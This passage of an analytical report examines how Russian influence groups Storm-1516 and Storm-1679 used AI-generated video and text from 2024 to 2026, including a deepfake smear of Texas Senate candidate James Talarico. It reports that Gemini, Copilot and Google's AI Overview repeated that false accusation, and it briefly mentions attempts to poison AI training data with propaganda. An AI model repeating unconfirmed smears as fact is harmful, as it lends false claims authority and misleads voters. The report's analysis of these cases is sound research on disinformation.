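The larger problem is that analysts can count only the AI content they recognise. They will count a clumsy deepfake of a president but may mistake a good imitation of an unknown person's voice for a real recording. The claim that audiences are good at spotting deepfakes has the same problem, since nobody counts the ones that everyone missed. Microsoft also cannot easily check what happens in private messages, where Watts thought people were easiest to fool.

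In May 2024 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence believed a Storm-1516 video about a CIA troll farm, one of the group's first election stories, had a synthetic voice. Microsoft cited that article in August as a source on the group's forgeries, but described the video only as fake whistleblower testimony, without mentioning the synthetic voice. The only example of Russian AI use in the election that Microsoft had named by then was a 30-second video from the Rybar group of immigrant zombies massing on the US border.

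The argument about deepfakes also does not cover text, which was important to the second stage of Storm-1516's method. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Its operators mostly copied articles from other sites with small changes until 20 September, when they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite them. They revealed this by leaving some of the model's notes in the published text, including one explaining that the article favoured Republicans and Trump.

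After the site started using AI, it published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones and the site equally credible. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had made other changes at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

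This partly answers Watts's remark that more content need not be good content. DC Weekly published much more content, which was no better than before but not noticeably worse. Most of these articles served to make the site look like a real newspaper. People could still have invented the scandals that Storm-1516 published among them, so Watts may have been right about where the ideas came from while underrating how AI helped deliver them.

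According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise used generative AI to write false stories quickly for a network of at least 100 websites. The Treasury said the center built its own server for the AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block the work, and that the GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. This effort suggests that the center found AI useful.

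In its September report, Microsoft still named Volga Flood, its new name for Rybar, as a leading Russian user of AI to do more than the group's staff could alone. ODNI judged that month that Russia had made more AI content about the election than any other country, in text, images, audio and video. An ODNI official declined to say how much, according to TimesLIVE's *Russia produced most AI content to sway presidential vote* (2024). ODNI also wrote that AI was helping to improve and speed up influence operations but had not revolutionised them, which is close to Watts's view if his claim is limited to video.

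### The tools of 2024 or AI in general

Most of Watts's reasons depended on the tools of the time, and his "not quite there" and "yet" allow for improvement. His argument about effort holds only while making a synthetic scene takes more work than editing a video or hiring a performer. Viewers can spot a fake Putin only if it has noticeable flaws. In its April report, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, Microsoft warned that if a sophisticated deepfake did appear before the vote, its makers would probably use a tool that was not yet on the market, and it called this point critical.

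His points about audiences should last longer, because people will probably still be easier to fool when they are alone or frightened, however good the software gets. In April Microsoft had added that imitations of little-known people deceive better than imitations of famous ones, because viewers have nothing to compare them with. The autumn's two disputed videos fit that rule. The Harris deepfake imitated one of the most familiar people in the country and barely spread, while the Walz video, if it was a deepfake, imitated someone few viewers had seen before. Storm-1516's method relies on unknown witnesses, so it stood to gain more than most groups from better video tools.

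Only the creativity argument sounds like a claim about AI in general, and even there Watts was reporting what he had seen up to 2024. It also matters less than it seems, because propagandists can come up with the ideas themselves and use AI only to make the footage. By 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, was calling AI-generated videos and images "the new norm" in foreign influence operations, so the return to small edits that Watts described did not last.

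## The growth of AI-made video and its reach, 2025 and 2026

### Microsoft's 2025 count

Microsoft (2025) wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 that the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" in the previous six months, whereas a year earlier the company's Clint Watts had said that Russian groups had gone back to small edits. The report added that combining AI with hacking techniques such as phishing had made influence operations more effective, easier to scale and harder to trace.

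The main evidence is a chart of AI-made samples that Microsoft attributed to hostile states, arranged by posting date from January 2023 to July 2025. Press accounts put the July 2025 figure at more than 200, but differed on how steeply it had risen since 2024. Readers cannot resolve this disagreement from the chart, because its scale runs to 250 but it has no printed totals.

Those 200 samples came from several states, not only Russia, and the chart does not separate video from other content. It includes only samples that Microsoft assessed, so the count would also rise if its analysts looked harder. Even so, the increase is probably real. In September 2024 Watts had spoken of "hundreds" of instances in 14 months, while the chart shows over 200 samples in a single month. The comparison assumes that a "sample" in 2025 is roughly what Watts meant by an "instance".

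A second chart shows average scores for the sophistication and impact of AI content from China, Iran and Russia. The impact score combines the content's potential stakes, its reach and how long it stays online. A fake about a war could therefore score high with a fairly small audience, so the score doesn't measure how many people saw the content.

Microsoft also listed new methods, including digital copies of trusted news presenters, cloned voices, and attempts to slip propaganda into the data used to train AI models. It thought the critical change was the appearance of "AI-first actors", which prefer AI content to older kinds of forgery and flood the internet with it. Microsoft believed they aim to numb audiences and exhaust the systems that detect fakes. It did not name any groups in this passage, so it is unclear whether it meant Storm-1516 or Storm-1679.

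### The thousand videos of early 2026

According to The Ukrainian Week, MTAC recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, or about 11 a day. The figure probably comes from Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation of the group, which the magazine drew on, although Meduza's summary of that investigation does not include it.

There are reasons to doubt that Storm-1516 made 1,000 separate AI videos in three months. Bloomberg found just over 190 of its stories in more than two and a half years. The group worked twice as fast in early 2026 as it had a year before, and by late March it was releasing new stories almost daily. But even at one story a day, it would have released only 90 in the quarter, so 1,000 videos would mean about 11 per story.

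The group could have made that many videos by producing each story in several languages and lengths. Microsoft may also have counted videos from other Russian groups, such as Storm-1679, which makes many short fake news clips. The Ukrainian Week's account is imprecise. It says over 40% of the narratives in these videos were aimed at undermining support for Ukraine, while Meduza gives that share for all the stories Storm-1516 has produced.

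The meaning of "AI-generated" in this count is also uncertain. The Ukrainian Week says most of the performers in the group's videos are filmed in St Petersburg and AI generates the faces only in some cases. That is hard to reconcile with 1,000 fully synthetic videos in a quarter. The count is more plausible if Microsoft included filmed scenes with an AI voice or an altered face, and Meduza says the group processes its sound and pictures with AI.

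The number is high on any of these readings. It averages more than 330 videos a month, which exceeds the top of the scale on Microsoft's 2025 chart, even though that chart covered several countries and was not limited to video. The figure is most safely treated as a count of Russian AI-assisted videos, many of them probably Storm-1516's.

### Storm-1679 turns to AI

The figures for Storm-1679 come from Check First and Reset Tech, two organisations that investigate online disinformation and call the activity Operation Overload. They counted 230 pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 65, and the researchers attributed much of the increase to AI tools.

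Some of the growth may have had other causes. The second period included the US presidential election and Germany's federal election, while the first ended before the Paris Olympics began. Researchers who have followed a group for a year also get better at finding its work.

The additional material did not necessarily win the group a larger audience, and ISD still called its influence underwhelming in 2025. The group depended on somebody famous sharing a fake. In February 2025 Elon Musk shared a fake E! News clip, linked to the operation, that claimed the US aid agency USAID had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. The clip relied on a stolen logo, as the group's clips had before it took up AI. Musk owns X and had more than 200 million followers there, so his post mattered far more to the clip's reach than how it was made.

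### What cheaper video changed

Someone had to find, pay and record a performer for each of Storm-1516's staged videos. The Ukrainian Week argues that a convincing video of a whistleblower no longer requires an actor or a director.

Fact-checkers identified the supposed Cartier employee of 2023, but they can't trace an invented face to a real person. AI voices could also remove the Eastern European accents that gave away many of the group's performers.

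Lower costs from using AI may explain how the group covered so many countries at once. Meduza reports that Bloomberg counted several dozen items targeting Hungary around its parliamentary election in spring 2026, and more than 25 about Armenia, which was to vote in June. About a third of all the group's stories dealt with elections outside Ukraine. Having more money to hire performers could also explain this reach.

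The group has also begun making false news clips like Storm-1679's. One of its stories in 2026 was a fake BBC report that a stolen Cézanne had turned up in Zelensky's office. When both groups make such clips with similar tools, a clip's style is a weaker clue to who made it.

The way the group's fakes are distributed seems to have changed much less than the way they are made. An X account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, had published almost 60 of them, equal to nearly a third of the stories Bloomberg found. Its owner is unknown. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it and restored it a week later without comment. Large accounts are a more promising target for platforms than individual videos, because an account with that many followers takes much longer to replace than a fake witness, which an AI tool can produce in minutes.

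### Comparing the evidence on reach

Bloomberg, Clemson University and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, have each measured this activity. Bloomberg counted stories, and Clemson's researchers measured how much of a conversation one story took up. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* covers fake reports that carry the names of real news organisations.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Does it measure exposure? |
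|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Storm-1516's stories, August 2023 to April 2026 | More than 190 | No |
| NewsGuard | Fake reports using real outlets' names | Reportedly 906, under 163 names | No |
| Clemson | Share of X discussion of Zelensky in the week after a false story | About 7.5% | Partly |

None of these figures is limited to AI-made material. Bloomberg's total suggests that Storm-1516 sped up. VIGINUM had counted 77 operations by early March 2025, so the group would have added more than 110 in the next 13 months, about twice as many a month as before. However, the two teams may have defined a "story" differently.

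NewsGuard reported that the use of trusted media brands had risen by 850% in a year. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was low, and a count of forgeries would rise just as fast if nobody watched them. It also matters whether clips or claims are counted. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025), NewsGuard had debunked only 25 false claims from Matryoshka, or Storm-1679, since the start of the war. One false claim can appear in many clips, so a group can use AI to make many more clips without inventing many new claims.

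The Ukrainian Week, citing NewsGuard's research, writes that in 2025 Storm-1516 generated more false content than the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. This much-repeated comparison has the same problem. It ranks them by output, and the state outlets are weakened competitors, which Euromaidan Press describes as declining after sanctions and bans in Europe.

Clemson's 7.5% figure is a closer measure of what people saw. That story may have done nearly as well as the 2023 tale of the murdered Egyptian journalist, because the 35% that Clemson found for the earlier tale covered only 48 hours. If a story took 35% of the conversation for two days and then vanished, it would average 10% over a week in which the number of posts stayed level.

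View counts for single posts are the most common evidence of reach, and they vary widely. A post with an invented story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, had at least 2.3 million views, according to The Ukrainian Week, and was still on X without a warning label in June 2026. A few such posts are weak evidence of how many people see a typical video. If Microsoft's count of 1,000 videos in a quarter is right, researchers and journalists have described only a small fraction of them, so most of them probably went almost unnoticed.

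### The Talarico deepfake

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted two videos attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. A man in the videos, using the name of one of Talarico's former pupils, falsely accused him of a sexual assault in 2012, when Talarico taught at a San Antonio middle school. Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz almost exactly two years earlier.

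This time there was little doubt about the use of AI. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the real former pupil said he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him. He called the videos "very bad AI" and suspected that somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook account. Hive's detection tool rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but flaws in the videos also suggested AI. The lips did not match the sound, the body and background barely moved, and the voice was flat.

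Using a real person made the story easier to disprove, because he could be contacted. He denied it the day after the videos appeared. But anyone who looked up his name would find a man of the right age who had been in Talarico's class.

On 21 October, Graphika, a company that studies influence operations, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence and judged them very likely to be deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) also named the group. These findings come from independent researchers, not Microsoft.

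The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to a count the security company Alethea gave the *New York Times*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* mistakenly gives the figure as 850,000 people rather than views. X suspended the account that posted the videos.

The Walz video had drawn nearly 5 million views in less than a day, almost six times as many. Two years of progress in AI had evidently not guaranteed Storm-1516 a bigger audience for much the same story. The comparison is imperfect, because a vice-presidential candidate attracts more attention than a Senate candidate and the two posts had different promoters, but it suggests that growth in output doesn't necessarily bring growth in reach.

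### Copilot and Google repeat the claim

Almost a day after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, also repeated it and cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

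The likely cause is what researchers call a data void, a subject on which no reliable information exists yet. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no reports of the accusation from established outlets. A chatbot that looked for information that morning would have found the fake and very little to contradict it. NewsGuard's question was also difficult because somebody had accused Talarico, though only through a deepfake. A good answer would have said that the accusation came from an anonymous account and that nobody had confirmed it.

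Microsoft had less excuse than most companies, because its analysts had described Storm-1516's false witnesses in April 2024 and attributed the Walz video to the group that October. In September 2026 Microsoft and Google announced safeguards for the midterm elections, and Microsoft acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". Its chatbot still repeated the group's story the following month. Knowing how a group works evidently does little to keep its fakes out of a chatbot's answers unless someone recognises each new one and gets a warning into the system within hours.

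Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and once led the US intelligence office responsible for foreign influence, argues that chatbots give propaganda "the authority of an answer rather than a post", which seems right. She also thinks chatbots help propaganda reach a much broader audience than any social media meme could, but she gives no figures for how many people asked a chatbot the question. Most of those who asked had probably already heard the accusation. The chatbot falsely confirmed it for them, which may do more harm per person than briefly seeing a post on X but does not make the audience larger.

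Brandt leaves open whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or merely benefited from them. The group's usual method fits either explanation, because the fake news sites it uses to support a story can also appear in chatbots' searches.

### Why the result does not measure the effect

CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected his victory over the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton. He became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988. The videos did not stop him from winning, but they may have lost him some votes, or won him some from people angry at the smear. It is impossible to tell which from the final count.

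*Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the race also involved the country's most expensive Senate campaigns. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Paxton's history of scandals had put off some moderate and college-educated Republicans. Some Texans had voted before the videos appeared, and the figure of 850,000 views does not show how many viewers lived in Texas.

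An American group called Citizens for Sanity also posted six AI-made video ads mocking Talarico during the campaign, according to PolitiFact. One showed a lifelike copy of him preaching in the street with a sign around his neck reading "God is nonbinary". A researcher measuring the effect of Storm-1516's Russian videos would have to separate it from the effect of ads like these, which voters may have seen in the same feed.
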